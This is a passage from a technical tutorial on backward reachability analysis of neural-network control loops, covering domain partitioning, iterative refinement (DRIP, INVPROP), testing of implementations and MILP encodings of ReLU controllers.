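One step on an undivided domain takes four LPs per state variable, two for R̄ and two for P̄, or 24 for the quadrotor. The formula in the conference paper gives half as many because it leaves out the programs for R̄.

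For the ground robot, which has two state variables, Rober and colleagues computed nine steps, splitting R̄ into 16 cells at each step and solving 612 LPs in total. The whole run took 2.35 seconds on a desktop processor, or just under 4 milliseconds per LP including the CROWN calls. At that speed, the quadrotor's 24 LPs would take about a tenth of a second.

Much of this time goes into preparing the programs rather than solving them. The LPs for different cells differ only in their numbers, so the modelling software can compile the problem once and substitute new values for each cell. When Rober and colleagues made only this change to a large quadrotor run, the time fell from 3,796 to 2,064 seconds.

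CROWN takes a small part of the total computing time for controllers of this size. The controllers in the linear experiments have between 10 and 40 neurons, and Zhang and colleagues used CROWN to bound classifiers with more than 10,000 neurons in about a minute on one processor core. A much larger controller would make CROWN slower and its bounds looser, but the LPs would stay the same size.

### A test for every implementation

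The containment proof is about the mathematics and doesn't cover the code. A simple simulation can catch many mistakes:

1. Draw many states at random from a region larger than R̄.
2. Run the real network on each state and simulate one step.
3. Keep the states that land in T.
4. Check that every one of them lies in P̄.

The proof rules out any state outside P̄ landing in the target. If one does, either the code or one of the assumptions is wrong, unless the violation is about as small as the solver's rounding error.

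An easy mistake in CROWN is to ignore the signs of the weights and use only upper lines for the upper bound and only lower lines for the lower bound. In the one-variable loop this gives x ≤ u ≤ 0.5x, and the LPs return [−0.667, 0]. This box looks plausible but leaves out half of P. The test exposes the error because the state 0.3 lies outside the box but moves to 0.6, which is in T. The test also catches a swapped minimum and maximum, because the swap gives an empty box, which excludes every state that lands in T.

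The sampling region has to be larger than R̄ for the test to detect a mistake in R̄. In the earlier loop, wrong control limits gave the box [0, 1.5] although P was [1.5, 2]. Samples from that box almost never land in the target, so the test passes even though the box is wrong. Samples from [−5, 5] would expose the error. If the analysis assumes a state region X, the samples should come from X.

Two further checks help locate a fault. Every state that lands in T should lie in R̄, and every sampled state inside R̄ should satisfy Φx + β ≤ π(x) ≤ Ψx + α. If the state-region and control-limit assumptions hold and both checks pass but the main test fails, the fault is probably in the last set of LPs.

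Counting the samples that land in the target is also useful, because in higher dimensions there can be very few. With control limits of ±4, R̄ for the quadrotor has 8,000 times the volume of the target. If the network gave the same command throughout, P would have the same volume as the target, and only about six of 50,000 uniform samples from R̄ would reach the target. Drawing a next state from T and a control from U and solving for the previous state avoids the parts of R̄ from which no control reaches the target. But these samples all lie in R for the assumed U, so they can't be used to detect an error in U.

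Passing this test does not prove soundness. If the part of P that the box misses takes up 1/100,000 of the sampled region, 50,000 samples will all miss it about 61% of the time. More systematic searches can fail as well. *SoundnessBench* (2024) describes 26 networks with 206 planted counterexamples, which are inputs that violate the property being checked but that training has hidden from the usual gradient-based attacks. Running verifiers on these networks exposed bugs in three well-established tools, α,β-CROWN, Marabou and NeuralSAT. The benchmark later became part of an annual verifier competition. The competition report, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025), explains that nobody knows the right answer to most hard problems, so an unsound claim of safety can go unnoticed when no tool finds a counterexample.

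Small loops with a known answer provide the missing ground truth for testing backprojection code. For the one-variable loop, a correct implementation with the area rule should return [−2, 2] for R̄, 0.75x ± 0.5 for the bounds and [−6/7, 6/7] for P̄. Comparing against these values also catches faults that make the result too loose. For example, code that picked the wrong slopes and returned [−2, 2] for P̄ would always pass the sampling test.

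## Splitting the input domain into cells

In the one-variable loop, a single pair of lines over the whole box R̄ = [−2, 2] gives bounds of ±0.857, while the exact bounds are ±0.5. Splitting R̄ into smaller boxes, or cells, and giving each cell its own pair of lines can reduce this slack. Everett and colleagues split the set of initial states this way in forward analysis, and Rober and colleagues apply the same idea to R̄.

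### Why smaller cells give tighter bounds

For an unstable ReLU neuron with input range [l, r], the upper line is farthest from the ReLU at z = 0, where the gap is −lr/(r − l). This gap is at most a quarter of the range's width, and the gap below the ReLU is at most half the width, so halving the range halves the worst possible error. In the loop, both neurons have ranges of width 4 on [−2, 2], and their upper lines are 0.75 above the ReLU at z = 0.

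In a small enough cell, many neurons are stable and add no error. If all neurons are stable, the linear programs represent the controller exactly. Deeper networks benefit further because narrower ranges in the first layer also narrow the ranges in later layers.

For smooth activation functions the error shrinks faster, roughly with the square of the width. Albool and Shoukry (2026) show in *BernBRS* that, for networks with polynomial activations, halving a neuron's input interval divides the gap between its two lines by about four.

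### The procedure and its guarantee

The partitioned method computes R̄ as before and then works cell by cell:

1. Cut R̄ into cells that together cover it.
2. Run CROWN on each cell.
3. For each cell, solve two LPs per state variable, with the state confined to that cell.
4. Discard every cell whose LPs have no solution, and take the union of the boxes from the other cells.

The union contains P because every state in P lies in at least one cell, and the containment proof for a single box applies to each cell separately. An infeasible cell therefore contains no state of P and can be discarded.

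Neighbouring cells have to share their faces so that no state falls between them. The code should discard a cell only if the solver returns a definite "infeasible". If the solver stops without an answer, the safe choice is to keep the whole cell.

### One, two and three cells

With two equal cells, each cell of the one-variable loop has one stable neuron. On [0, 2], the input of the first neuron, x + 1, is always positive, so the neuron outputs exactly x + 1. The input of the second, x − 1, ranges over [−1, 1], and the upper line for this neuron is 0.5x. The control therefore satisfies

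u ≥ (x + 1) − 0.5x − 1 = 0.5x.

To reach the target, the state must also satisfy x + u ≤ 1, so 1.5x ≤ 1 and x ≤ 0.667. The cell [−2, 0] gives the mirror image, and the union is [−0.667, 0.667].

Three equal cells give the exact answer. In the middle cell, from −2/3 to 2/3, the first neuron is always on and the second always off, so both bounds reduce to u = x. The next state is 2x, and the LPs return [−0.5, 0.5]. In the right-hand cell, from 2/3 to 2, the second neuron is still unstable, and CROWN gives u ≥ 0.25x + 0.5. The next state is then at least 1.25x + 0.5, which is 4/3 or more throughout the cell. The target's upper limit is 1, so the LPs are infeasible. By symmetry, the left-hand cell is infeasible too, so both outer cells are ruled out even though their bounds are not exact.

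| Equal cells | Bound on \|x\| |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.857 |
| 2 | 0.667 |
| 3 | 0.5 (exact) |
| 4 | 0.5 (exact) |
| 5 | 0.514 |

Five cells do slightly worse than three. One of the five runs from 0.4 to 1.2, so it contains both the edge of P at 0.5 and the corner of the network at x = 1. With three or four cells, no cell contains both. So the positions of the cuts can matter as much as their number.

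### Keeping the union or boxing it

In more than one dimension, cells also reduce the slack that comes from the shape of a box. For the double integrator with the braking controller, the single box had four times the area of P. Cutting R̄ into five strips by velocity, each 0.5 wide, reduces the total area from 5 to about 2.06. The state (5.5, 1), a false alarm for the single box, lies outside all five strips because the one containing velocity 1 ends at position 4.75.

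This gain disappears if the program then draws one box around the union. The five strips together span positions 3.75 to 5.75 and velocities −1.25 to 1.25, so the enclosing box is R̄ again. HyBReach-LP, the multi-step algorithm in the longer paper by Rober and colleagues, draws such a box after each step because it needs a single domain over which to relax the controller in later steps. For a one-step check, an analyst can keep the boxes separate and test each one against the starting states.

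As the cells shrink, the union closes in on P, and the single box closes in on the smallest box around P.

### What a grid costs

With n state variables and r cells, each step takes at most 2nr LPs, plus the 2n that compute R̄. If a cell's first LP is infeasible, the other 2n − 1 can be skipped.

The conference paper by Rober and colleagues used a uniform grid, which divides every variable into the same number of equal parts. With s parts per variable, there are r = sⁿ cells. Five parts give 25 cells in two dimensions and 15,625 in six, so the six-variable quadrotor requires 187,500 LPs per step. Halving the edges of every cell would multiply the number of LPs by 64.

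In a grid of 5 × 5 × 5 × 5 × 5 × 5 cells, only 3⁶ = 729 of the 15,625 cells do not touch the boundary of R̄. The other 95% form the outer layer, where a few large cells might have been enough to prove infeasibility if P sits well inside R̄.

A grid can have more parts in some directions than in others. The braking controller depends only on velocity, so splitting its R̄ by position leaves CROWN's bounds unchanged. Uneven grids work well when the analyst knows which variables most affect the controller's output, but this is rarely obvious for a trained network with six inputs.

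### Guided partitioning

In the longer paper, Rober and colleagues replace the grid with an algorithm that chooses where to cut:

1. Draw random states from R̄, simulate one step from each, and keep those that land in the target. The smallest box Q around the remaining samples is an estimate of where P lies.
2. Start a list of cells that contains only R̄.
3. Take the cell farthest from Q. If it contains samples, cut it so that all of them end up in one piece. If it contains none, cut it in half.
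4. Check whether each new piece can satisfy the LP constraints at all. If it can't, or if its volume is below a chosen minimum, the algorithm never cuts it again.
5. Put both pieces back in the list, ordered by their distance from Q, and return to step 3. Stop when the list holds r cells, the budget, or when no remaining cell qualifies for another cut.

The algorithm measures distance with an L1 norm, which adds up the absolute differences in each coordinate. Cutting the farthest cell first makes sense because distant cells stretch the final box. Cutting inside Q would not help, because every sample lies in P, so any box that contains P also contains Q, however tight the relaxation is.

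That last argument assumes that the result is one box. With the braking controller, P reaches all four sides of R̄, so Q would cover nearly all of R̄ and we would estimate no gain from splitting. Cuts inside Q would still help an analyst who keeps the union, as the five strips show.

Guided cuts also avoid the exponential growth in the number of cells. Suppose the program cuts R̄ along the upper side of Q in the first variable, then cuts the piece that contains Q along the lower side, and continues through the other variables. Each cut removes one slab, leaving 2n slabs and the core Q, or 13 cells for n = 6. A full grid through the same 12 planes has 3⁶ = 729 cells. The slabs are still long in the other directions, so some need further cuts, but the program can make them only where necessary.

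The count of 2·n·r LPs leaves out the feasibility checks in step 4. Reaching r cells takes r − 1 cuts with two checks each, or 2(r − 1) checks. With 750 cells and six variables, that is 1,498 checks in addition to 9,000 LPs.

### Why poor samples cannot make the result unsafe

The algorithm uses samples only to decide where to cut, since they cannot prove that a region is free of dangerous states. Every cut replaces a cell with two pieces that cover it, CROWN's bounds hold on each piece, and the algorithm removes a piece only when its LPs are infeasible. The proof that the union contains P therefore does not depend on Q.

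The one-variable loop shows how the quality of the samples affects the bound. Suppose the samples that reach the target run from −0.49 to 0.49, and the program splits the domain at those two points. The bound on the middle cell is exact. On the right-hand cell, [0.49, 2], the LPs allow x up to 0.505, and the union over all three cells is [−0.505, 0.505]. This is tighter than the bound from a grid of five cells.

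Now suppose the samples happened to range only from −0.3 to 0.2. Cutting at those two points gives [−0.583, 0.615], which is looser. Halving each of the two outer cells tightens the result to [−0.519, 0.518]. The poor estimate adds two cells to the computation, but both intervals contain all of P, so neither excludes a dangerous state.

Dropping cells merely because they contain no samples would break this guarantee. In the unlucky case, the result would be [−0.3, 0.2], and the state 0.45, which moves to 0.9, would wrongly count as safe.

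In six dimensions, few uniform samples from R̄ may reach the target, so Q could be a very rough guide. If none reach it, there is no Q, so the program needs a fallback, such as halving the largest cell. The proof doesn't depend on the samples, so they don't have to be uniform. When A is invertible, the program can find members of P much faster by drawing samples backward from T and U, as in the test for implementations, and keeping those that the real network sends into T.

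### Cheaper and fewer linear programs

Two further changes reduce computation without affecting the box. The first is to parametrise the LPs, so that the modelling software compiles them once and reuses them for every cell. Rober and colleagues use the Python library cvxpy, in which the code declares the cell's edges and the entries of Φ, Ψ, β and α as parameters.

The second change, which the paper calls SkipLP, avoids solving some LPs. As the program works through the cells, it keeps one box around the results so far. An LP over a cell cannot return a value beyond the cell's edge, so if the cell's upper edge in xₖ lies below the upper side of the box, maximising xₖ over that cell cannot enlarge the box, and the program skips the LP. A cell entirely inside the current box needs none of its LPs.

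The number of LPs that SkipLP skips depends on the order of the cells. Starting with the cell that contains the samples gives a large box early, so the program can skip more of the later LPs. SkipLP also works only when the output is a single box. An analyst who wants the union of the cells' boxes has to solve the LPs for every feasible cell.

On the double integrator, the two changes together cut the running time of HyBReach-LP from 2.24 to 0.84 seconds.

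### Guided against uniform cuts

Rober and colleagues also compared uniform and guided partitioning on the double integrator, with a controller that has two hidden layers of five ReLU neurons. They treated the error of a uniform 100 × 100 grid as the best the method can achieve. Guided partitioning reached this error in 2 seconds, while a uniform 12 × 12 grid took 5 seconds and did not reach it. Plots of the cells show that the uniform grid does worse because it keeps refining parts of R̄ that are far from P and cannot affect the result.

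The reference error is not zero because the run covers several time steps, and some of the error that builds up between steps remains no matter how finely the program splits R̄. Rober, Everett and colleagues found in *A Hybrid Partitioning Strategy for Backward Reachability of Neural Feedback Loops* (2022) that also splitting the target set reduces this error.

The larger test uses the quadrotor, which the longer paper models as three double integrators, one for each direction in space. Its controller has two hidden layers of 20 ReLU neurons. The vehicle starts about five units away from an obstacle, moves towards it at a speed of about 0.97, and has to avoid it for six steps. Rober and colleagues ran the verification in four configurations:

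| Configuration | Running time |
|---|---|
| Uniform grid, 15,625 cells | 3,796 s |
| Uniform grid, parametrised LPs | 2,064 s |
| Uniform grid, parametrised LPs, SkipLP | 1,365 s |
| Guided cuts, parametrised LPs, SkipLP | 28 s |

All four runs use HyBReach-LP, so their results differ only because of how they cut the input domain and handle the LPs. Five parts per variable was the coarsest uniform grid sufficient to prove safety, so it is a fair baseline. The guided run was limited to 750 cells.

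Parametrised LPs speed up the run by a factor of 1.8, SkipLP by another 1.5 and guided cuts by another 49, for a total of 136. The guided budget allows 21 times fewer cells than the grid, which doesn't fully account for the factor of 49. The run may have stopped before reaching the budget, which is an upper limit. SkipLP may also skip a larger share of the LPs when the cells follow the shape of the problem.

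The table gives a single time for each configuration, for one scenario and one controller. It also doesn't show how much time guided cuts would save without the other two changes. Still, a factor of 49 is too large to be timing noise, and it is consistent with the double integrator results.

### Branch and bound

Guided partitioning resembles branch and bound, the standard approach in neural network verification. A branch-and-bound program keeps a list of unsettled regions, computes bounds for each, drops those that the bounds settle and splits the others. Verifiers usually choose each split by its estimated improvement to the bounds, whereas guided partitioning uses the distance from a sampled estimate.

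*Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026), a tutorial, describes the version that splits only the input domain. It works forward from a box of inputs, looking for a lower bound on a function over that box. Its simplest rule cuts the longest edge. This is easy to apply to R̄, but the longest edge depends on the units, so changing a position from metres to centimetres could change the cuts. The tutorial also notes that cuts along different dimensions can improve the bound by very different amounts. The method is fast because it replaces the LP solver with bound propagation, which runs on graphics processors and can handle tens of thousands of cells. A grid of 15,625 cells would be an ordinary workload.

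Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, also work forward, but on the whole feedback loop over several time steps. Their algorithm, CLIPPER, can cut the set of initial states, the set of states at a later step, or the input range of a single neuron. It chooses among these cuts by using gradients to estimate how much each would improve the bound. On two benchmarks, with 96 subproblems each, allowing cuts at any time step instead of only cutting the initial states reduced the volume of the final reachable set by factors of 1.4 and 1.7, and took 25% and 15% longer.

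Albool and Shoukry's BernBRS runs backward, like BReach-LP. Given a box of inputs and a target for the network's output, it computes an over-approximation and an under-approximation of the inputs that lead to that target. At each step it either halves the range of an input variable or splits one or more neurons.

The choice is based on an exact formula for the gap between the upper and lower bounds that BernBRS computes for an output. The formula adds one term per neuron, equal to the gap between the neuron's two bounding lines times the output's sensitivity to that neuron. Splitting a neuron's range in half removes about three quarters of its own term. Halving an input variable's range shrinks every term a little, in proportion to how much that variable contributes to each neuron's range.

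If d input variables contribute equally to the gap, halving the range of one removes about 44% of the gap for d = 2 and 16% for d = 6, but only 0.13% for an image with 784 pixels. In a controller with 40 neurons that contribute equally, splitting one neuron removes about 2%. Splitting the inputs is therefore better for a controller with two or six inputs, but nearly useless for an image classifier. These figures assume polynomial activations, but the ranking is the same for ReLU, where halving the range of one of six inputs removes roughly 8% and making one of 40 neurons stable removes 2.5%.

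Splitting the input domain can fail to tighten the over-approximation when the input has many dimensions. Albool and Shoukry compared BernBRS with the CROWN-based method of Rober and colleagues, which they reimplemented for polynomial activations and ran for about the same time. In 108 runs with image classifiers, this baseline made a median of 4,095 input cuts, yet in 105 runs its over-approximation was still the whole starting box. That many cuts can halve every cell only about twelve times, and even the smallest images have 784 pixels. BernBRS made about 400 splits per run and usually got a tighter set, although for some of the largest networks it barely improved on the whole box.

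None of these classifiers resembles a six-input ReLU controller, so the result is weak evidence about how guided partitioning would perform on the quadrotor. It does show that input cells stop working as the number of inputs grows. BernBRS handles this by splitting several neurons at once, much as the slabs around Q are built. Each split cuts off the two tails of one neuron's range, and the next split applies only to the middle. Splitting p neurons this way creates at most 2p + 1 regions, whereas dividing every range into three would create 3ᵖ.

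## Shrinking the domain with the set just computed

Splitting covers R̄ with smaller cells. An analyst can also throw most of R̄ away. One pass of CROWN and the linear programs gives a box P̄ that contains P, and CROWN needs only a bounded set that contains P, so P̄ can serve as the next relaxation domain. Everett and colleagues built DRIP around this loop:

1. Start from a bounded set D₀ that contains P, such as R̄.
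2. Run CROWN on the current set Dₖ.
3. Solve two LPs per state variable with the state confined to Dₖ. The resulting box is Dₖ₊₁.
4. Return to step 2, and stop when the box no longer shrinks noticeably.

In the one-variable loop x⁺ = x + u, the network clips x to [−1, 1] and the target is [−1, 1]. The first round starts from R̄ = [−2, 2] and returns [−0.857, 0.857]. On this smaller box, x + 1 is positive and x − 1 is negative, so both neurons are stable and CROWN's two bounds coincide at u = x. The second round therefore returns [−0.5, 0.5], which is exactly P.

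The loop also recovers from a poor starting domain. One pass from [−10, 10] gives a looser bound than ignoring the network altogether, but further rounds correct this:

| Starting domain | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [−2, 2] | 0.857 | 0.5 | | |
| [−10, 10] | 3.55 | 1.39 | 0.64 | 0.5 |

The entries are bounds on |x|. Each round divides a large bound by about three, so even starting from [−1000, 1000], the method reaches the exact answer in eight rounds.

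### Why every round stays sound

We prove by induction that every Dₖ contains P. D₀ contains P by assumption. The containment proof for a single pass uses only the fact that R̄ contains P, so it also works with Dₖ in place of R̄. Therefore, if Dₖ contains P, so does Dₖ₊₁.

The LPs keep the state inside Dₖ, so Dₖ₊₁ is never larger than Dₖ. The analyst can stop after any round and still have a valid bound.

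If one round cuts off part of P, the next round relaxes the controller on a domain that is too small, and no later round can restore the missing states. Solver rounding matters more than in a single pass, so an implementation should widen the box slightly in every round.

### Where the loop stalls

The proof doesn't guarantee that the sets shrink all the way to P, and Everett and colleagues leave the convergence of their method to future work. A small example shows how the loop can get stuck. Let

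x⁺ = 0.5x + u, π(x) = ReLU(x−1) − ReLU(x−2), T = [−1, 1], U = [0, 1].

The network outputs 0 up to x = 1, then rises to 1 at x = 2 and stays there. P = [−2, 4/3] and R̄ = [−4, 2]. On R̄, the second neuron is off and the first neuron's input ranges from −5 to 1. Most of that range is negative, so CROWN's area rule chooses 0 as the lower line. The LP then allows u = 0 at x = 2, which gives a next state of 1, inside the target, although the network actually outputs 1 there and moves the system to 2.

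Later rounds raise the lower end of the box from −4 to −2.5, then to −2.15, with a limit of −2. The upper end stays at 2 because the neuron's input range remains mostly negative, so CROWN keeps choosing the same lower line. The lower line x − 1 would have given an upper end of 4/3 in the first round.

The loop can also stall because of the box's shape. For the double integrator with the braking controller, R̄ is already the smallest box around P, so the loop stops immediately with an area of 5, four times that of P.

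### Bounds on the target's faces

DRIP addresses the shape problem by replacing boxes with polytopes, bounded sets with flat sides in any direction. It writes the target as A_T x ≤ b_T, with one row for each face. CROWN then bounds the whole step from x to A_T x⁺, dynamics included, instead of bounding the controller alone. This gives a matrix M and a vector q such that

Mx + q ≤ A_T x⁺ for every x in the current domain.

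A state in P also satisfies A_T x⁺ ≤ b_T, and therefore Mx ≤ b_T − q. DRIP adds these inequalities to those describing the current domain to get the next domain, without solving an LP.

For the braking controller, the face p⁺ ≤ 5 gives p + 0.55v ≤ 5.0625, and the opposite face gives p + 0.55v ≥ 4.4375. The same two inequalities reduced the area from 5 to 1.56 when the analyst picked the direction p + 0.55v by hand. DRIP finds the direction automatically, which is useful in six dimensions, where it is hard to guess.

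Bounding a face directly can also cancel errors between controls. If a face depends on u₁ − u₂ and both outputs are copies of the same neuron, the weights cancel before CROWN introduces any slack. BReach-LP bounds the two controls separately, so it would allow them to differ.

DRIP can keep states that BReach-LP would exclude, because it checks each face separately, while the LPs of BReach-LP require one control to satisfy all faces together. Suppose a very loose relaxation of the double integrator bounds the control only to [−1, 1]. The state (3.8, 1) then passes the test for every face of the obstacle [4.5, 5] × [−0.25, 0.25]. But a control low enough to bring the velocity down to 0.25 leaves the mass at position 4.425 or less, short of the obstacle, so an LP would exclude this state. The difference matters less as the bounds on the controller tighten.

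### Relaxing over a polytope

CROWN normally computes neuron ranges over a box, and enclosing a polytope in a box would bring back much of the slack. Everett and colleagues avoid this by describing the polytope through its corners. Every point in it is a weighted average of the corners, x = Vs, where the columns of V are the corners and the weights s are nonnegative and add up to 1. The set of all such weights is a simplex. DRIP places V in front of the closed loop as an extra linear layer and runs CROWN with the simplex as the input set.

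The minimum of an affine function over a simplex is the smallest of its values at the corners. For example, a neuron with input p + 0.55v − 4 is unstable over the braking controller's R̄, where its input ranges from −0.94 to 2.44. Over the polytope, the input ranges from 0.44 to 1.06, so the neuron is always on and adds no error.

The number of corners limits this approach because each corner adds a neuron to the extra layer. With a box as the target, each round adds up to 2n inequalities for n state variables. For a quadrotor with six variables, five rounds give up to 72 inequalities, and a polytope in six dimensions with 72 faces can have more than 50,000 corners. The paper therefore includes a variant, DRIP-HPoly, which still returns the polytope but relaxes the closed loop over the enclosing box.

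### What DRIP's experiments show

The main experiment separates the effects of the three ideas. Everett and colleagues computed five steps for the double integrator without partitioning, using a controller with two hidden layers of five neurons each. They compared BReach-LP, BReach-LP with the refinement loop added, DRIP-HPoly and full DRIP.

Five rounds of the loop with boxes tightened the sets substantially, but further rounds did not help. Five rounds with polytopes gave nearly perfect bounds on the first three steps, but the bounds on the last two were still somewhat loose. Relaxing over the polytope instead of its enclosing box tightened those as well. Overall, the error at the final step was 371 times smaller than with BReach-LP, at a similar running time of about 0.3 seconds.

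The error in this experiment is the excess area of the computed set divided by the area of the true set. Rober and colleagues compare with the tightest box around the true set, so the two papers' errors aren't comparable. Under DRIP's measure even the tightest box has an error, so part of the factor of 371 comes from the change of shape. That factor is also measured at the last of five steps, after errors have built up, so the gain for a single step should be smaller.

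The second experiment uses the ground robot, with a controller of two hidden layers of ten neurons. Everett and colleagues split the target into four cells, ran 15 rounds for each and took the convex hull of the four results. The resulting one-step set lies entirely inside the target, so a robot that starts outside the target can never enter it. If it did, its last state before entering would lie in this set, and therefore already in the target. The same robot had previously required 16 cells per step.

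### Using the target to bound neurons inside the network

DRIP narrows a neuron's range by shrinking the set of states. INVPROP, the algorithm of Kotha and colleagues, also uses the target constraint directly, bounding each neuron over only the states that the network sends into the target.

Their toy network computes y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(x+1) for x between −2 and 2, and the target is 1 ≤ y ≤ 1.02. The first neuron's input is x. The input limits alone give the range [−2, 2], and working back from the output alone gives x ≤ 1.02. Using both at once gives [0, 0.01], about 300 times narrower than the overlap of the other two ranges. The refinement loop would also get close here, reaching [−0.004, 0.01] after three rounds, because the neuron's input is the state itself. In deeper layers, a neuron's input depends on the state in a more complicated way, and bounding it directly can give a much tighter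 range than a box of states would.

The one-variable loop shows how INVPROP does this without an LP solver. For a state in P, the next state satisfies x⁺ ≤ 1, so for any number γ ≥ 0

x ≤ x + γ(1 − x⁺).

On [−2, 2], CROWN gives x⁺ ≥ 1.75x − 0.5, so x ≤ x + γ(1.5 − 1.75x). Setting γ = 0 ignores the target and gives x ≤ 2. Setting γ = 0.5 lowers the bound to 1, and γ = 4/7 lowers it to 6/7, which matches the LP. Every γ ≥ 0 gives a valid bound, so the program can improve γ by gradient ascent and stop at any time.

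Replacing x on the left by the input of any neuron gives a range for that neuron over P. INVPROP tightens these ranges from the last layer back to the first and then repeats, because each range depends on all the others. It also optimises the slopes of the neurons' lower lines, which would end the first stall above because a slope of 1 gives the exact bound of 4/3. Bounding every neuron against the target takes computation that grows with the square of the network's depth, compared with linear growth for ordinary bound propagation. For deep networks, Kotha and colleagues suggest applying the target constraint only to layers near the output.

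### Checking the comparison with ReBReach-LP

Kotha and colleagues compared INVPROP with ReBReach-LP, which refines BReach-LP over several steps, on ten steps of the double integrator. They measured the approximation ratio, the volume of the computed set divided by the volume of the true set, so a ratio of 1 is perfect.

| Method | Input branching | Approximation ratio | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReBReach-LP | yes | 4,021 | 42.9 s |
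| INVPROP | no | 1.46 | 17.9 s |

Hardware does not seem to explain the difference. Kotha and colleagues report running all control experiments on a machine with two Xeon Gold processors, and list graphics cards only for their other experiments. ReBReach-LP had one advantage in the settings, since it could split its input domain and INVPROP did not.

In other respects the settings favour INVPROP. It describes each set with 40 half-planes at evenly spaced angles, while ReBReach-LP returns boxes. It also stacks copies of the closed loop into a single network and bounds the new layers against the original obstacle, which avoids much of the error that builds up from step to step. INVPROP's result depends heavily on repeated tightening, which reduced the volume at step ten by about four orders of magnitude. The ratio of 4,021 therefore shows how badly errors can compound over ten steps, but gives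 little information about the gap after one step.

The speed advantage is weaker evidence. INVPROP was 2.4 times faster, but Rober and colleagues made HyBReach-LP 2.7 times faster on the double integrator just by reusing compiled LPs and skipping unnecessary ones. The comparison doesn't include HyBReach-LP, and it omits DRIP because DRIP's implementation became numerically unstable over ten steps. Kotha and colleagues say that INVPROP also gave tighter bounds than DRIP in preliminary experiments, but they give no figures.

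On the six-variable quadrotor, INVPROP took 214 seconds without partitioning, while ReBReach-LP took 662 seconds with 15,625 partitions. The paper reports that INVPROP's set is 257 times smaller, but the volumes in its table, 0.064 and 0.0000249, differ by a factor of about 2,570, so one of these figures probably has a misplaced decimal point. INVPROP does much better either way, but the baseline again uses a very large number of partitions, and guided cuts would avoid most of them.

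### Nonlinear dynamics

DRIP's bounds assume linear dynamics. In the FABRIC paper, Akinwande and colleagues extend the loop to nonlinear systems with an algorithm called DRiPy. In each round, DRiPy computes piecewise-linear upper and lower bounds on every nonlinear term of the dynamics over the current domain, solves two mixed-integer programs per state variable, and replaces the domain with the resulting box. It stops when the old box is less than 1% larger than the new one, or after ten rounds.

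DRiPy starts from the operating domain and needs no control limits. DRIP's published algorithm uses control limits for its first domain, but the corollary that justifies its loop requires only an initial set that contains P, and gives R̄ as an example.

Akinwande and colleagues tested three systems, each with three sizes of controller, over five steps. The table shows the results for the smallest controllers. HyBReach-MILP is the earlier mixed-integer method for nonlinear systems.

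| System | HyBReach-MILP | DRiPy, one round | DRiPy, refined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart (4 states) | 0.144 in 1.1 s | 0.167 in 1.6 s | 0.042 in 5.2 s |
| Car (4 states) | 1,840 in 5,501 s | 151 in 61 s | 40 in 1,898 s |
| Aircraft attitude (6 states) | 373,000 in 1,872 s | 25,700 in 78 s | 125 in 1,166 s |

Each entry gives the volume of the computed set and the running time. The last two columns use the same code on the same processor, so comparing them shows the effect of refinement. Refinement made the sets about four times smaller for the cart and the car and about 200 times smaller for the aircraft. It took 3 to 31 times longer.

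For the aircraft, the volume comparison with HyBReach-MILP gives a factor of more than 2,900, but HyBReach-MILP's set is close to vacuous, with 63% of the volume of the whole operating domain. Its solver often hit the limit of 900 seconds per call, and it had to use a coarser approximation of the aircraft's dynamics to finish at all. Akinwande and colleagues compare the computed volumes only with one another, so the results don't show how much larger the refined sets are than the true ones.

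The mixed-integer programs can represent a ReLU controller exactly on any bounded domain, given enough time to solve them. Most of the gain from refinement therefore probably comes from the piecewise-linear bounds on the dynamics, which tighten as the domain shrinks. Smaller domains also make the programs easier to solve, which matters when they hit a time limit.

### When to refine and when to split

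Refinement works best when P is much smaller than R̄ and the network is nearly linear on P. Wide control limits often create this situation because they enlarge R̄ without affecting P. The amount of computation also grows slowly with dimension. One round on an undivided domain takes a CROWN run and 2n LPs, so ten rounds for the quadrotor would take 120 LPs, compared with up to 187,500 for a grid of 15,625 cells. However, rounds have to run one after another, while cells can run in parallel.

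Refinement cannot remove slack caused by bends in the network inside P, because every sound domain contains those bends. The braking controller is an example. P includes velocities from −1.25 to 1.25, and the network bends at −1 and 1. DRIP's polytope therefore stalls at an area of 1.56, while splitting separates the bends:

| Domain for the braking controller | Area of the result |
|---|---|
| One box, any number of rounds | 5 |
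| Two boxes, cut at v = 0 | 3.13 |
| One polytope, any number of rounds | 1.56 |
| Two polytopes, cut at v = 0 | 1.41 |
| Three polytopes, cut at v = −1 and v = 1 | 1.25 (exact) |

A cut can also end a stall caused by a badly chosen line. In the example that settled at [−2, 2], any cut between 0 and 1 gives the exact set [−2, 4/3], because the network always outputs 0 to the left of the cut and CROWN chooses the lower line x − 1 to the right.

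The two methods can be combined without changing the proof. Within a cell C, the loop starts from a set that contains P ∩ C, and by induction the set still contains P ∩ C after every round. The union over all cells therefore contains P. A sensible order is to refine R̄ first, which takes little computation and leaves a smaller domain, then to split that domain and refine within each cell.

The evidence for combining them comes mainly from outside control. Kotha and colleagues bounded the inputs that a small two-input classifier treats as in-distribution. One convex set from INVPROP had an approximation ratio of 4.39 and took 3.8 seconds. Splitting the input into four quadrants reduced the ratio to 1.14 and took 12 seconds. An exact mixed-integer method restricted to a single convex set took 1,562 seconds and reached only 1.47. The true set isn't convex, so four convex pieces can fit it more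 closely than one.

Later tools build both operations into one search. In *PREMAP* (2024), Zhang, Wang and colleagues cut along inputs or neurons and choose each cut by how much it should reduce the volume of the result. They point out that INVPROP has no comparable way to choose cuts, and report that their method performs about as well as INVPROP on neural network controllers. *Clip-and-Verify* (2025) adds shrinking to branch and bound in ordinary network verification. Each round, it shrinks the input box using the linear constraints already available, including those from splitting a neuron, and all neurons then share the smaller box.

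The braking controller shows why the two operations help each other. Over all of R̄, the constraint p + 0.55v ≤ 5.0625 cannot lower the largest position below 5.75, because v can be as low as −1.25. In the half where v ≥ 0, the same constraint lowers the largest position to 5.0625, and running CROWN again on that half lowers it to 5.

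## Encoding the controller exactly with binary variables

Splitting and shrinking the domain reduce the error by leaving fewer unstable neurons, but each one that remains still contributes error. A mixed-integer linear program (MILP), an LP in which some variables must be whole numbers, can remove this error. It describes a ReLU controller exactly by using one binary variable, either 0 or 1, for each unstable neuron.

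### Four inequalities and a switch

Let y = ReLU(z), and suppose that z stays in [l, r], with l < 0 < r, for every state in the domain. The encoding adds a binary variable d and four inequalities:

- y ≥ 0
- y ≥ z
- y ≤ r·d
- y ≤ z − l(1 − d)

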